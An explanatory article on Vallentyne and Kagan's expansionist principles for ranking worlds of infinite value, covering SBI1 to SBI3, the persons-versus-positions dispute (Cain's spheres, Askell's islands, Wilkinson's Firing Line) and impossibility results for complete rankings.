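# Vallentyne and Kagan's expansionism for comparing worlds of infinite value

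## The problem of infinite totals and Vallentyne and Kagan's answer

Expansionism is a view in value theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes one state of affairs better than another. It applies to worlds that contain infinitely many good or bad things. Comparing such worlds by their total value is difficult because the total is infinite or does not exist. An expansionist instead compares the totals within a limited region and then expands that region. One world is better if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher, whichever region the expansion starts from. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan set out the view's principles in "Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1997).

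The worlds in question may include the actual one. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, argued that cosmology makes it probable that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of value, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. So a theory that ranks acts by the total value of the resulting world would treat ending world hunger and causing a famine as equivalent. Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis" and thought that any theory that leads to it should be rejected.

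### Two worlds with the same total

A location, in Vallentyne and Kagan's sense, is anything that value attaches to before any adding up, such as a person, a time or a region of space. A finitely additive theory values any finite set of locations by adding the value at each. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, with people as the locations and their welfare as the value. The definition leaves open how such a theory should value infinitely many locations, which is the question the paper tries to answer. People who reject addition even for finite sets, such as egalitarians, do not have this particular problem.

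The paper's first example has time running in discrete steps, with no beginning and no end. One world has 2 units of value at every time and the other has 1:

| Time | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | … | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Second world | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Vallentyne and Kagan thought that an additive theorist will want to call the first world better, given that the times are the same in both. Ordinary addition does not rank it higher, because it assigns both worlds the same infinite total.

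Georg Cantor's infinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, don't help either, although they do distinguish some infinities from others. Two collections have the same size in Cantor's sense if their members pair off one to one. The first world has two units of value at each time, and the second has one. If we number the units in each world, both lists run 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, so the units pair off with none left over. The two totals are therefore equal, because twice an infinite number is the same number in Cantor's arithmetic.

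Other worlds have no total, because the result depends on the order in which their values are added. If infinitely many locations have value +1 and infinitely many have −1, the running total grows to infinity in the repeating pattern +1, +1, −1 but falls to minus infinity in the pattern +1, −1, −1. Even a series that converges in one order can diverge in another. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, gave the example 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + ..., which approaches about 0.307 in that order but grows without limit if the positive terms are taken in ever larger batches. If the locations are people, no order is the right one, so Lauwers and Vallentyne accept a sum over people only where every order gives the same finite number.

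### Earlier rules for an endless future

The problem first arose in economics, when the mathematician Frank Ramsey tried in the 1920s to add up welfare over an unending series of generations. In 1965, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker worked out ways to compare two such series without totalling either. They subtracted one series from the other at each time and tracked the running total of the differences.

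The idea has two main versions. Under the overtaking criterion, a world is better if its running total is strictly ahead from some time onwards. The catching-up criterion is more generous. Lauwers and Vallentyne put it this way, with *U* and *V* as the two worlds and *t* as the time:

*U* is at least as good as *V* if and only if lim inf (*T* → ∞) of Σ (*t* = 1 to *T*) (*U*ₜ − *V*ₜ) ≥ 0.

The lower limit, "lim inf", is the lowest level to which the running total keeps returning, or keeps coming arbitrarily close. The two criteria give different results for 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …. The running difference is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never drops below zero, so the first series is at least as good under catching-up. In the other direction, the running difference keeps returning to −1, so the second series is not at least as good as the first, and the first is strictly better. Overtaking gives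 no verdict, because the first series' lead falls to zero at every second step.

Vallentyne introduced a rule of this kind to philosophy in 1993, in "Utilitarianism and Infinite Utility", for outcomes with an infinitely long future. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, applied it to a pair that amounts to 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The cumulative total of the first stays one unit ahead, so the rule ranks the first as better, which sounds right. But the first sequence is also a reordering of the second, obtained by moving every 0 two places later, the first 1 one place earlier and every other 1 two places earlier. Anyone who thinks reordering can never matter, even reordering of infinitely many locations, has to reject the verdict, and Vallentyne conceded that additive theorists face a genuine puzzle.

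Rules that compare running totals need a starting point. Bostrom imagined an immortal who enjoys 3, 2, 3, 2, … units of value on successive days in one world and 4, 0, 4, 0, … in another. From the fourth day on, the immortal's total is always higher in the first world, so the rule ranks that world as better. But if the same pattern also extends back through an endless past, the immortal has already enjoyed an infinite amount in both worlds by any given day, and neither running total ever passes the other. Yet the first world still averages 2.5 units a day, compared with 2 in the second.

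The locations also need an order, which is a worse problem if they are people. Lauwers and Vallentyne compared a world of 1, 1, −1, repeating forever, with a world of zeros. In that order, the first world is ahead throughout. If the same people are listed as −1, −1, 1, repeating, the world of zeros is ahead. Unlike the order of times, the order in which people are listed is arbitrary. If the condition counted as met whenever some listing met it, each world would be better than the other. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) makes a related objection to the economists' approach, that if a single generation can hold infinitely many people, the order of generations does not put those people in a sequence.

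### The Basic Idea and its first strengthening

The bibliography of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* describes the 1997 paper as an "abstract generalization of the core idea" in Vallentyne's earlier one. The generalization drops the starting point and, at first, the order too. In place of the stretch of time up to some date, Vallentyne and Kagan compare worlds over any finite set of locations. Their weakest principle is this:

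Vallentyne and Kagan's Basic Idea is that if two worlds have exactly the same locations, and the first has a larger total than the second over every finite set of those locations, then the first world is better.

The Basic Idea ranks a world with value 2 at every location above one with value 1 at every location, but it settles few other cases. Because a single location is a finite set, the first world must be better at every location to be ranked above the second. The Basic Idea therefore gives no verdict on 1, 2, 2, 2, … against 2, 1, 1, 1, …, even though the first world is one unit worse at one location and one unit better at infinitely many.

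The next principle, SBI1 (for "Strengthened Basic Idea"), tolerates local defeats as long as they get swamped:

Under *SBI1*, the first of two worlds with exactly the same locations is better if you can enlarge any finite set of locations to a finite set where the first world's total value is higher, and stays higher by at least some positive amount *k* whichever finite set of further locations you add.

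In the example the differences are −1, +1, +1, +1, …. On the first location alone, the first world is behind by 1. Adding a second location makes the two worlds level, and adding a third puts the first world ahead by 1. Each further location increases its lead. Whatever the starting locations, the first world leads by at least 1 on any set of three or more, so *k* = 1 satisfies the condition and the first world is better. The order of the locations makes no difference to this result.

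Lauwers and Vallentyne later proved that SBI1 is equivalent to a plainer rule, which takes the difference in value at each location and adds up the gains and losses separately. The first world is better if its total gains exceed its total losses. If both totals are infinite, the rule gives no verdict. The rules agree because, if the losses are finite and smaller than the gains, some finite set of locations already contains more gain than the total loss across all locations, so adding more locations can't reverse the lead. If the losses are infinite, adding enough of them can cancel any lead. Vallentyne, as co-author, was content to replace the "complex and arcane language" of SBI1 with the simpler version.

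Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero argued in 2000 that additive theorists should not accept even the Basic Idea. They imagined a soccer team with infinitely many players, one for each integer, with talent equal to that number. In the version Lauwers and Vallentyne focus on, a trainer raises the talent at every position by one unit. The team still has exactly one player at each level of talent. Hamkins and Montero held that two worlds with the same pattern of value are equally good, so on their view the training achieved nothing.

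Lauwers and Vallentyne answered with an argument from three premises, two of which Hamkins and Montero accept. The first is that if two worlds have finite sums, the one with the larger sum is better. The second is that a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good. The third and most important premise is that the ranking of two worlds depends only on the differences between them, location by location. Raising one location from 0 to 1 in a world with 0 everywhere increases the sum from 0 to 1, so the result is better. Raising all the other locations to 1 gives a world at least as good as that one, so 1 everywhere is better than 0 everywhere. The differences between 2 everywhere and 1 everywhere are the same, so by the third premise 2 everywhere is better than 1 everywhere. The trained soccer team is better for the same reason.

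The argument then depends on the third premise. Additive theories always satisfy it in the finite case, which gives an additive theorist good reason to keep it. But they also satisfy the same-pattern principle in the finite case, so consistency with finite worlds cannot decide between the two principles. Lauwers and Vallentyne pointed out that in the infinite case the same two teams can be matched so that every pair is equal, or so that one team is better in every pair, and they found it implausible to call such teams equally good. They granted that one can deny their premise without contradiction. Still, it seems the more natural principle to keep for anyone drawn to addition because gains and losses are what matter.

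### Locations with a natural order

SBI1 fails as soon as gains and losses are both infinite. Let the locations be the whole numbers. The first world has 3 at every even position and 0 at every odd one, and the second has 1 everywhere:

| Position | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | … | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | … |
| Second world | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
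| Difference | … | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | … |

Ten even positions give the first world a lead of 20. Adding 21 odd positions puts it behind by 1, and adding another even position puts it ahead again. Further additions can always reverse either world's lead, so SBI1 does not rank the two worlds. Most people would still say that the first world is better, since it averages 1.5 against 1.

The lack of a verdict seems silly because nobody surveying this line would skip the even positions and collect 21 odd ones. Vallentyne and Kagan next ruled out such collections where the locations have what they called an essential natural order, an arrangement that belongs to them by their nature. They suggested that times and regions of space have such an order and that people do not. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* illustrates the difference by noting that you can list people by height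 or by their passion for Voltaire, whereas getting from one place to another means going through the places in between.

Bostrom complained that Vallentyne and Kagan never clearly defined the notion, and said that they really need a metric, a measure of distance. This seems right, because the strongest of the principles depends on equal gaps, and an order alone doesn't establish that gaps are equal. For example, you can know that Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday without knowing that it is equally far from both.

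SBI2, in Bostrom's simplified version, has the same form as SBI1 but replaces arbitrary finite sets with bounded regions, which on a line are unbroken runs of positions. This change is enough to rank the world of 3s and 0s as better, because it has the higher total over any run of four or more neighbouring positions. Bostrom's example of the everlasting person has the same pattern of differences, so the same ranking follows.

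SBI3, from page 17 of the paper, adds a restriction on how the regions grow:

Suppose two worlds have exactly the same locations. Under SBI3, the first world is better if every bounded region has a bounded uniform expansion in which the first world has more total value than the second, and it still has more in all further bounded uniform expansions.

An expansion is a sequence of regions, each containing the one before. It is uniform if every step adds "a band of constant width" on all sides. On the line, a uniform expansion from a centre *c* contains the 2*r* + 1 positions from *c* − *r* to *c* + *r* as *r* increases. Either *r* + 1 or *r* of these are even, so the first world's lead in the table above is either 2(*r* + 1) − *r* = *r* + 2 or 2*r* − (*r* + 1) = *r* − 1. Wherever the centre is, the lead is positive from *r* = 2 onwards and grows without limit. Starting from a region that favours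 the second world, such as a hundred scattered odd positions, only delays this result, because the widening bands soon fill the gaps.

Because SBI3 requires regions to grow uniformly, it can rank some pairs that SBI2, which requires only unbroken regions, cannot. In one such pair, the first world has all its 3s at the positive positions and 0 everywhere else, while the second still has 1 everywhere. The first world is then better by 2 at each positive position and worse by 1 at every other position. SBI2 cannot rank the pair because a region that may grow on one side only can be extended leftwards until any lead the first world has is gone. If the region instead grows equally on both sides of a centre *c*, the first world's lead at radius *r* is *r* + 3*c* − 1 once the region reaches both halves of the line. Even with a centre at *c* = −10, well inside the half where the first world is worse,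 that world moves ahead at *r* = 32 and stays ahead. The same happens at some radius for every other centre.

The restriction matters even more in two dimensions. On a grid with a difference of +2 in every even column and −1 in every odd one, a region free to take any shape could extend along a single odd column and add only losses. If it must grow by a band of constant width on every side, it also takes in the neighbouring columns. Bostrom reports that Vallentyne and Kagan went on to cover some cases with several dimensions and some, though not all, in which the two worlds have different locations.

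Each of these principles gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for one world to be better than another. So if a principle doesn't rank two worlds, it doesn't follow that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Another principle could still rank them.

Lauwers and Vallentyne think that when locations have no natural order, any two worlds with infinite gains and infinite losses between them are incomparable. They showed that this follows if we add the premise that a better world stays better after any number of transfers, even infinitely many, from locations above zero to locations below zero, provided no transfer pushes either location past zero. Suppose a world of infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s were better than a world of zeros. We could use the +1s to cancel every second −1, which would leave no gains and infinitely many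 losses. The premise implies that this result is still better than zeros, which is absurd. But Lauwers and Vallentyne explicitly declined to defend the premise. Their argument also applies only where there is no natural order, and the world of 3s and 0s shows how much difference an order can make.

### How large the lead must be

The *k* in SBI1 looks like fussiness. It matters when a world keeps its lead forever while the lead shrinks to nothing. Compare these two:

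| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 15/16 | … |
| Second world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | 1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/16 | … |
| Running lead | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

The first world is ahead on any finite set of locations that includes the first, since finitely many of the losses never add up to a full unit. Without the *k*, the first world would therefore be better, but with it SBI1 does not rank the two worlds, because the lead eventually falls below any *k* above zero. If *k* is one thousandth, for example, the lead is down to 1/1024 after eleven locations.

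Giving no verdict is the better result. Subtracting 1 from the value at every location in both worlds leaves the differences between them unchanged. The second world is then all zeros, and the first is 1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8, …, which sums to zero in any order. Two worlds with the same finite sum are equally good on any additive theory. Lauwers and Vallentyne, who use a mirror image of this example, therefore add to SBI1 the rule that two worlds are equally good if the total gains and total losses between them are finite and equal.

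The original wording of SBI1 included the *k*. Bostrom omits it from his main text as a technical complication but gives the original wording in a note. For SBI3, the ordered principle, accounts differ: the wording given above has no *k*, while Carlsmith summarizes Vallentyne and Kagan as requiring a lead of more than some fixed *k*, the same for every expansion. If the locations in the last table are positions on a line, the first world is better under the wording without a *k*, but Carlsmith's version does not rank the worlds. Anyone who applies SBI3 has good reason to include the *k*, because without it the principle contradicts ordinary addition in a case where ordinary addition works.

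Carlsmith's summary also differs from SBI1 in a smaller way, because it fixes one *k* in advance, while SBI1 lets you choose *k* after picking the starting set. This makes no difference for SBI1. If the net gain is finite, half of it works as *k* for every starting set, and if it is infinite, any *k* works. The choice of *k* also doesn't affect the world of 3s and 0s, where the lead grows past any fixed amount.

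## Whether value belongs to positions or to people

The even widening in SBI3 requires locations with distances between them, which positions in space and time have by nature and people do not. Vallentyne and Kagan's principles still leave open whether value belongs to positions or to people. The choice can reverse the ranking of infinite worlds, though it makes no difference for finite ones, where the total is the same whether you add up value by person or by place.

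*On infinite ethics* describes a room that houses one person at a time, forever. In one world each occupant lives for 100 happy years, and in another each lives for 1,000 slightly less happy years. The second world is better for every occupant, but the first is better at every moment. This creates a conflict between two principles that both seem undeniable. According to Pareto over persons, if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some and worse for none, that world is better. Pareto over positions is the same principle applied to positions in spacetime instead of people.

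An additive theorist who treats people as the locations of value might try to order them, say by height. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2021) objects that an infinite universe contains infinitely many people between 169 and 171 centimetres tall, so even a narrow band of heights holds an infinite total. A finite region of spacetime, by contrast, has room for only a finite amount of pleasure, or of most other things that might matter. SBI3 therefore cannot be applied when the locations are people. That leaves SBI1, which gives no ranking whenever one world has both infinite gains and infinite losses relative to the other. Lauwers and Vallentyne still call people the most natural choice of location for a moral theory.

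### Cain's growing sphere

In *Infinite Utility*, Cain (1995) gives a classic argument for counting people rather than positions. Infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite space. A sphere one foot across appears among them and grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers, and everyone outside it is happy. In the reverse case, those inside are happy and those outside suffer.

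With a sphere of suffering, each person is happy for a finite time at most and then suffers forever. With a sphere of happiness, each person suffers for a finite time at most and is then happy forever. Cain thought the second clearly preferable. But at any date the sphere has reached only finitely many people, so there are always infinitely many happy people outside the sphere of suffering. Cain aimed the case at Vallentyne's 1993 rule, which compares running totals over time and therefore ranks the sphere of suffering as better.

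The problem also arises when everyone is mortal and only finitely many people are alive at any time. In Cain's second case, a world begins with one person, its population triples every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. In the first version, people have a headache only in their first month. In the second, they have one in every month except the first. If a month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth +1, each life totals +959 in the first version and −959 in the second. But at least two thirds of the people alive at any time are in their first month, so the running total is always higher in the second version, where every life is bad.

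Expansionism differs from the 1993 rule because its regions grow in space as well as time. A region's total can therefore depend on how far it extends in each, as in this version of the spheres on a line from *On infinite ethics*. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on. Everyone starts happy, and person *n* becomes sad for good on day *n*. A happy day is worth +1 and a sad one −1. The first 20 people over the first 10 days have 145 happy days and 55 sad ones, a total of +90. The first 10 people over the first 20 days have 45 happy days and 155 sad ones, a total of −110. In the reverse world, where people start sad and become happy, the signs flip.

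The world of spreading sadness comes out better if the expanding region takes in more than one new person a day, and worse if it takes in fewer. At exactly one a day, the result depends on where the region starts. Specifying a band "of constant width" doesn't decide the comparison until someone says how many metres count as equal to a day. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) tried two expansions on Cain's sphere, one that grew faster than the sphere and one that kept pace with it, and got opposite results. On Askell's reading, expansionism ranks two worlds only if all the permitted expansions agree, so it doesn't rank these. Frank Arntzenius, a philosopher who reworked the view in 2014, was content with that. But every person has an eternity of happiness in one of these worlds and an eternity of misery in the other, so even the lack of a ranking is hard to accept.

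### Islands and planets

Askell's own counterexample gets a verdict out of expansionism, and it is the wrong one for anyone who counts people. Two worlds, Balmy and Blustery, each consist of infinitely many islands with four inhabitants apiece. The same people live in both worlds, but on different islands. They fall into three infinite groups:

| Group | In Balmy | In Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy, three on every island | happy, one on every second island |
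| Y | miserable, one on every second island | happy, one on every second island |
| Z | miserable, one on every second island | miserable, three on every island |

Balmy has three happy people on every island and Blustery has one, so as any region expands, Balmy's total welfare eventually exceeds Blustery's and stays higher. But everyone in X and Z fares the same in both worlds, and everyone in Y is better off in Blustery, so Blustery is better by Pareto over persons. Askell took this as a convincing refutation of expansionism, arguing that ethics is about how people fare and not particularly about where welfare is located in spacetime.

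Many people will still feel that Balmy is the better world. Askell suspects this is because they imagine a gamble in which an inhabitant of Balmy seems more likely to be happy. But the layout of the islands doesn't determine that chance. If you know you are one of these people but not which group you are in, you have no reason to hope for Balmy, because members of X and Z fare equally well in both worlds and members of Y do better in Blustery.

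*On infinite ethics* describes an infinite line of planets, each a utopia that will never have contact with the others. Moving the planets closer together changes nothing for the people who live on them. Suppose each utopia is worth 1 and the spacing shrinks from 10 units of distance to 9. A region that extends a distance *r* on both sides of its centre used to contain about 2*r*/10 planets and now contains about 2*r*/9, a gain of *r*/45. If the move also creates some hells with a combined value of −1,000, the gain outweighs them once *r* passes about 45,000, and it keeps growing. Expansionism therefore ranks the rearranged world as better, even though nobody in the utopias benefits. Hells worth −1,000,000 would only raise the distance to about 45 million, and the same reasoning applies to any finite amount of misery.

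Comparing averages instead of totals doesn't avoid the problem. Askell imagines an endless checkerboard where each square holds one person with a welfare of 2 and one with a welfare of 1, for an average of 1.5. If the people at 1 move further apart, until there is one for every four squares, the average over a large region rises to 1.8, even though nobody's welfare has changed.

Despite the spheres, Cain still saw a use for rules based on time. He suggested a compromise in which we look first at how each individual fares, and use Vallentyne's rule only where that does not settle the matter. If the people around the sphere live for just eighty years each, infinitely many of them have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones, whether it is a sphere of suffering or of happiness. In that case Cain preferred to keep the suffering inside. In defending positions, Wilkinson shows why this attractive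 compromise is inconsistent with some very plausible assumptions.

### The Shuffle and Firing Line

Wilkinson grants that the two Pareto principles conflict and illustrates it with a case called The Shuffle. Infinitely many dancers stand in single file, and the host can choose between two dances. Some places in the line are pleasant (1) and others are not (0):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
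|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dance, value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| First dance, dancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
| Second dance, value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second dance, dancer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 | … |

Positions 3, 7, 11 and so on have more value in the first dance and no position has less, so the first dance is better by Pareto over positions. But every dancer gets the same value in both dances, 1 if odd-numbered and 0 if even-numbered. Wilkinson's form of Pareto over persons includes the rule that two worlds are equally good if everyone fares the same in both, so by that rule the dances are equally good.

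Wilkinson has some sympathy with the dancers' side and rejects it because of what else it implies. In a case called Firing Line, infinitely many people stand in a row, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either every second person dies or every fifth person does, and the survivors all have equally pleasant lives. Call the first world *S* and the second *F*. Now take another pair of worlds, *S*′ and *F*′, where the same people stand in different places. Without names, this pair looks exactly like the original: every second person dies in *S*′ and every fifth in *F*′. Since infinitely many people meet each combination of fates, you can fill the places so that they fare like this:

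| People | *S* | *F* | *S*′ | *F*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers not divisible by 5 | live | live | live | live |
| Even numbers not divisible by 10 | die | live | live | die |
| 5, 25, 45, … | live | die | die | live |
| 15, 35, 55, … | live | die | live | die |
| Multiples of 10 | die | die | die | die |

The people numbered 15, 35, 55 and so on live in *S*′ and die in *F*, while everyone else fares the same in both. So *S*′ is better than *F* by Pareto over persons. The same people also live in *S* and die in *F*′, and again everyone else fares the same, so *S* is better than *F*′.

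If *F* is at least as good as *S*, then *F*′ is at least as good as *S*′, because the second pair differs from the first only in which people occupy which positions. But then *S* is better than *F*′, *F*′ is at least as good as *S*′, *S*′ is better than *F*, and *F* is at least as good as *S*, so *S* would be better than itself. If instead *S* is at least as good as *F*, a similar reshuffle that splits the people who die only in *S* leads to the same contradiction. So neither world is at least as good as the other, and they are incomparable.

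Wilkinson finds this unacceptable. In any run of four or more neighbours, more people die in *S* than in *F*, and it seems plain that killing half the line is worse than killing a fifth of it. Pareto over persons would still rule out a verdict if the alternative were to kill every 99th person. Expansionism gives the expected verdict in both cases.

Besides Pareto over persons, the argument needs three premises. Betterness must be transitive, so that the comparisons form a chain. The ranking of two worlds must not depend on which particular people fill the roles in them. And it must be possible for the same people to have stood elsewhere in the line. Askell, who derived the same kind of result in more general form, defends all three. Without the second, you could know everything about two worlds except who the people in them are, and still be unable to say which is better. Someone could deny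 the third by claiming that a person in a different place would have been a different person. But The Shuffle and the islands also depend on moving the same people around, so anyone who makes this claim must reject the best counterexamples to expansionism as well as the argument against its rival.

The premises also rule out Cain's compromise. Askell considered two chains of islands laid out like Balmy and Blustery but with no inhabitants in common. A four-world argument like the one above shows that these chains are incomparable too, even though Pareto over persons does not compare them directly. Anyone who ranks the balmier chain higher, as expansion does, has to give up Pareto over persons or one of the other premises.

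Wilkinson and Askell therefore agree about the implications of each view but disagree about which to accept. Wilkinson gives up Pareto over persons because a moral theory has to rank the outcomes that people actually choose between. Askell keeps it and accepts, as the least bad option, that almost all pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, while warning that this creates "highly troubling puzzles" about which acts are permissible.

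How serious that problem is depends on what our acts can affect. If an act changes the lives of only finitely many people, SBI1 ranks the outcomes by gains and losses, without using positions. Saving five people rather than one is better on either view. Outcomes are incomparable when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, which Wilkinson thinks is roughly true of any choice that influences infinitely many future people. *On infinite ethics* notes that current physics seems to limit our causal influence to finitely many people. If so, incomparability is a much less serious problem for Askell's position in practice than Firing Line suggests.

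Derek Parfit's account of persons gives another reason to doubt Pareto over persons, one unrelated to positions. He argued that a person's existence consists only in connected physical and mental events, and that we should therefore care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are. Suppose infinitely many people each have one good day in one world and 100,000 good days in another. Both worlds contain infinitely many good days, so someone who counts only experiences may see no difference between them, although the second is far better for every person. Parfit's argument doesn't help expansionism much, however. Askell's complaint about spacing still applies, because moving good experiences further apart doesn't change the experiences themselves.

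### Impartiality

A theory on which it matters where happiness occurs can look biased, as if some people counted for more because of where they live. Wilkinson's answer starts from Finite Anonymity, the principle that exchanging the values of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. Wilkinson's version of expansionism, which adds a clause for ties, satisfies this principle because any region large enough to contain the exchanged values has the same total as before. Discounting, which gives value less weight the further away it is, violates the principle because it ranks a benefit to a neighbour above the same benefit to a distant stranger.

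A stricter form of impartiality would require indifference even when infinitely many values change places. In a version of The Shuffle with the same two rows of values but every dancer in the same place, the second row is a reordering of the first. Yet the first dance is better for dancers 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so indifference would violate both Pareto principles. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes the same distinction for values spread over time, where a finite reordering never changes the value of a sequence but an infinite one can.

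Wilkinson holds that impartiality requires only that equally large groups of beneficiaries count equally. The two dances have equally many beneficiaries by Cantor's measure, since the two groups can be paired off one to one. But the first group includes everyone in the second and others as well. It is also denser, with one beneficiary in every two places rather than one in every four. If either inclusion or density is the right measure of size, the first group is larger, and ranking its benefit higher is no more biased than saving five people instead of one.

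Density is a sound measure for positions, because they cannot move. It is an odd measure for people, as Wilkinson admits, because a group would count as smaller whenever its members moved further apart. This happens in the original Shuffle, where the same dancers benefit from both dances. So the defence shows that expansionism doesn't favour some positions over others, but it won't persuade someone who thinks we should be impartial between people instead.

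### Worlds with the same pattern

Hamkins and Montero rejected both kinds of Pareto principle for infinite worlds. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), they argued that Vallentyne and Kagan's most inclusive principle conflicts with the idea that adding utility makes a world better. They then went further in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000) and rejected the Basic Idea itself, relying on the same-pattern principle, which they called Isomorphism.

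One of Hamkins and Montero's examples concerns Dan and Daniela, who each spend an eternity travelling from hell to heaven. Each day is one unit better than the day before, and there is no first or last day. Dan is a day ahead, so he is one unit better off on any given date. But both live through the same sequence of days, and Hamkins and Montero thought you should be indifferent between the two lives. If the worlds share their dates, expansionism ranks a world containing only Dan's life above one containing only Daniela's, because the lead of Dan's world grows by one unit with each day added to the region being compared.

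Askell replies that this is a problem for people who attach value to dates. Pareto over persons does not rank the two lives, because neither contains more welfare than the other. But Isomorphism does conflict with Pareto over persons in other cases. A copy of Balmy could have the same pattern of three happy people and one miserable person on each island, but with the people rearranged so that everyone in group Y is now happy and only those in Z are miserable. By Isomorphism the copy is exactly as good as Balmy, even though infinitely many people are better off in it and nobody is worse off. One can agree with Askell that names should not affect how two worlds rank, and still deny that each world's value depends only on its own pattern. The ranking can also depend on which people the two worlds share and how they fare in each.

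Lauwers and Vallentyne argued that only the differences at each location should count. They also pointed out that the infinite soccer team example is ambiguous until you say what the locations are. Suppose every player improves by one unit and then moves to the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every player is now more talented, but the talent at each position is unchanged, and Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team is no better. If the talent at each position rises instead, they hold that the team has improved. They treat positions as the locations for a soccer team, but think people are the natural choice for morality. Neither choice commits them to Isomorphism, which they accept only in a weaker form. In that form, two worlds are equally good if every matching of their locations that respects structure and pairs each shared location with itself also pairs equal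 values.

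## Pairs of worlds the principle cannot rank, and Wilkinson's repairs

Attaching value to positions, as Wilkinson does, makes many more pairs of worlds comparable, but not all of them. *On infinite ethics* compares a world of zeros with this one:

| Position | … | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | … | −1 | −1 | −1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Once a region with centre *c* and radius *r* includes position 0, it contains *r* + *c* positions with value +1 and *r* − *c* with value −1. Its total is therefore 100 + 2*c*, however large *r* becomes. This world is ahead by 100 when the centre is 0 but behind by 20 when the centre is −60, so SBI3 does not rank the pair. Carlsmith doubts that our intuitions give much guidance about it either.

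The principle also cannot rank the two worlds in a case Carlsmith takes from Bostrom. Two endless stretches of positions lie infinitely far apart. The first world has 2 throughout one stretch and 1 throughout the other, while the second world has 1 everywhere except for a single 2 in the second stretch. The first world is better at infinitely many positions and worse at only one. But a region that starts at that one position never reaches the other stretch, however far it expands, so the second world's total inside it stays 1 higher.

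### Why no usable ranking is complete

Better rules can fill some of these gaps, but not all. William Zame (in 2007) and Luc Lauwers (in 2010) proved that nobody can construct a transitive ranking that covers every pair of infinite worlds and satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Lauwers's proof needs only worlds in which every value is 0 or 1. The results originally concerned endless series of generations, but Askell showed that with minimal extra assumptions they hold for people too. They also hold for positions, so they apply to both sides of the dispute about locations.

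Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist. But as Tarsney and Wilkinson explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023), no finite formula states when one world ranks above another. One way to get such a ranking is to use an ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of whole numbers into "large" and "small". No finite set is large, and if you divide the whole numbers into three sets, exactly one of them is large. You could then call one world better than another if its running total is higher at a large set of steps.

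Carlsmith's essay shows how arbitrary the results can be. It compares the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … with a world of zeros. The first world's running total is 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …, so it is ahead at a third of the steps, behind at a third and level at the rest. One of these three sets is large, but which one depends on the ultrafilter, and nothing about the two worlds favours any of them. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that a theory of this kind would contain infinitely many brute facts about value, but they would still like to see more work on the idea.

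Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, gives up completeness for a weaker requirement, minimal completeness. A minimally complete ranking compares any two worlds that would result from the options in a decision an actual agent will face. It need not compare contrived worlds, or worlds with no history in common. Nobody can prove that a ranking meets this standard, but a realistic pair that it fails to compare shows that it doesn't.

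The standard also makes it easier to say which positions are the same in two worlds. An agent's options all share the same past, so you can identify a future position by its distances from four past points.

### SE1

Wilkinson's first version of expansionism, SE1 (for "spatiotemporal expansionism"), adapts SBI3 to spacetime. Let *E*(*r*, *P*) be the set of positions within distance *r* of a starting point *P*, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ give the value at each position in the two worlds.

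Under *SE1*, the first of two worlds with the same locations is better if, for every *P*, there is some distance *r*′ such that for all *r* > *r*′:

Σ (*x* in *E*(*r*, *P*)) (*V*₁(*x*) − *V*₂(*x*)) > 0.

The worlds are equally good if, from every *P*, the sum equals 0 at all sufficiently large distances.

SBI3 gives no condition for equality. It also lets the initial region have any shape, whereas SE1 starts from a point, so every region is a ball. Wilkinson thinks starting from a point has no drawback and lets the principle rank more pairs. SE1 also fixes how to weigh space against time by using the geometric distance *d*² = Δ*x*² + Δ*t*², where Δ*x* is the distance in space and Δ*t* the distance in time. As in Lauwers and Vallentyne's argument, only the differences between the worlds matter.

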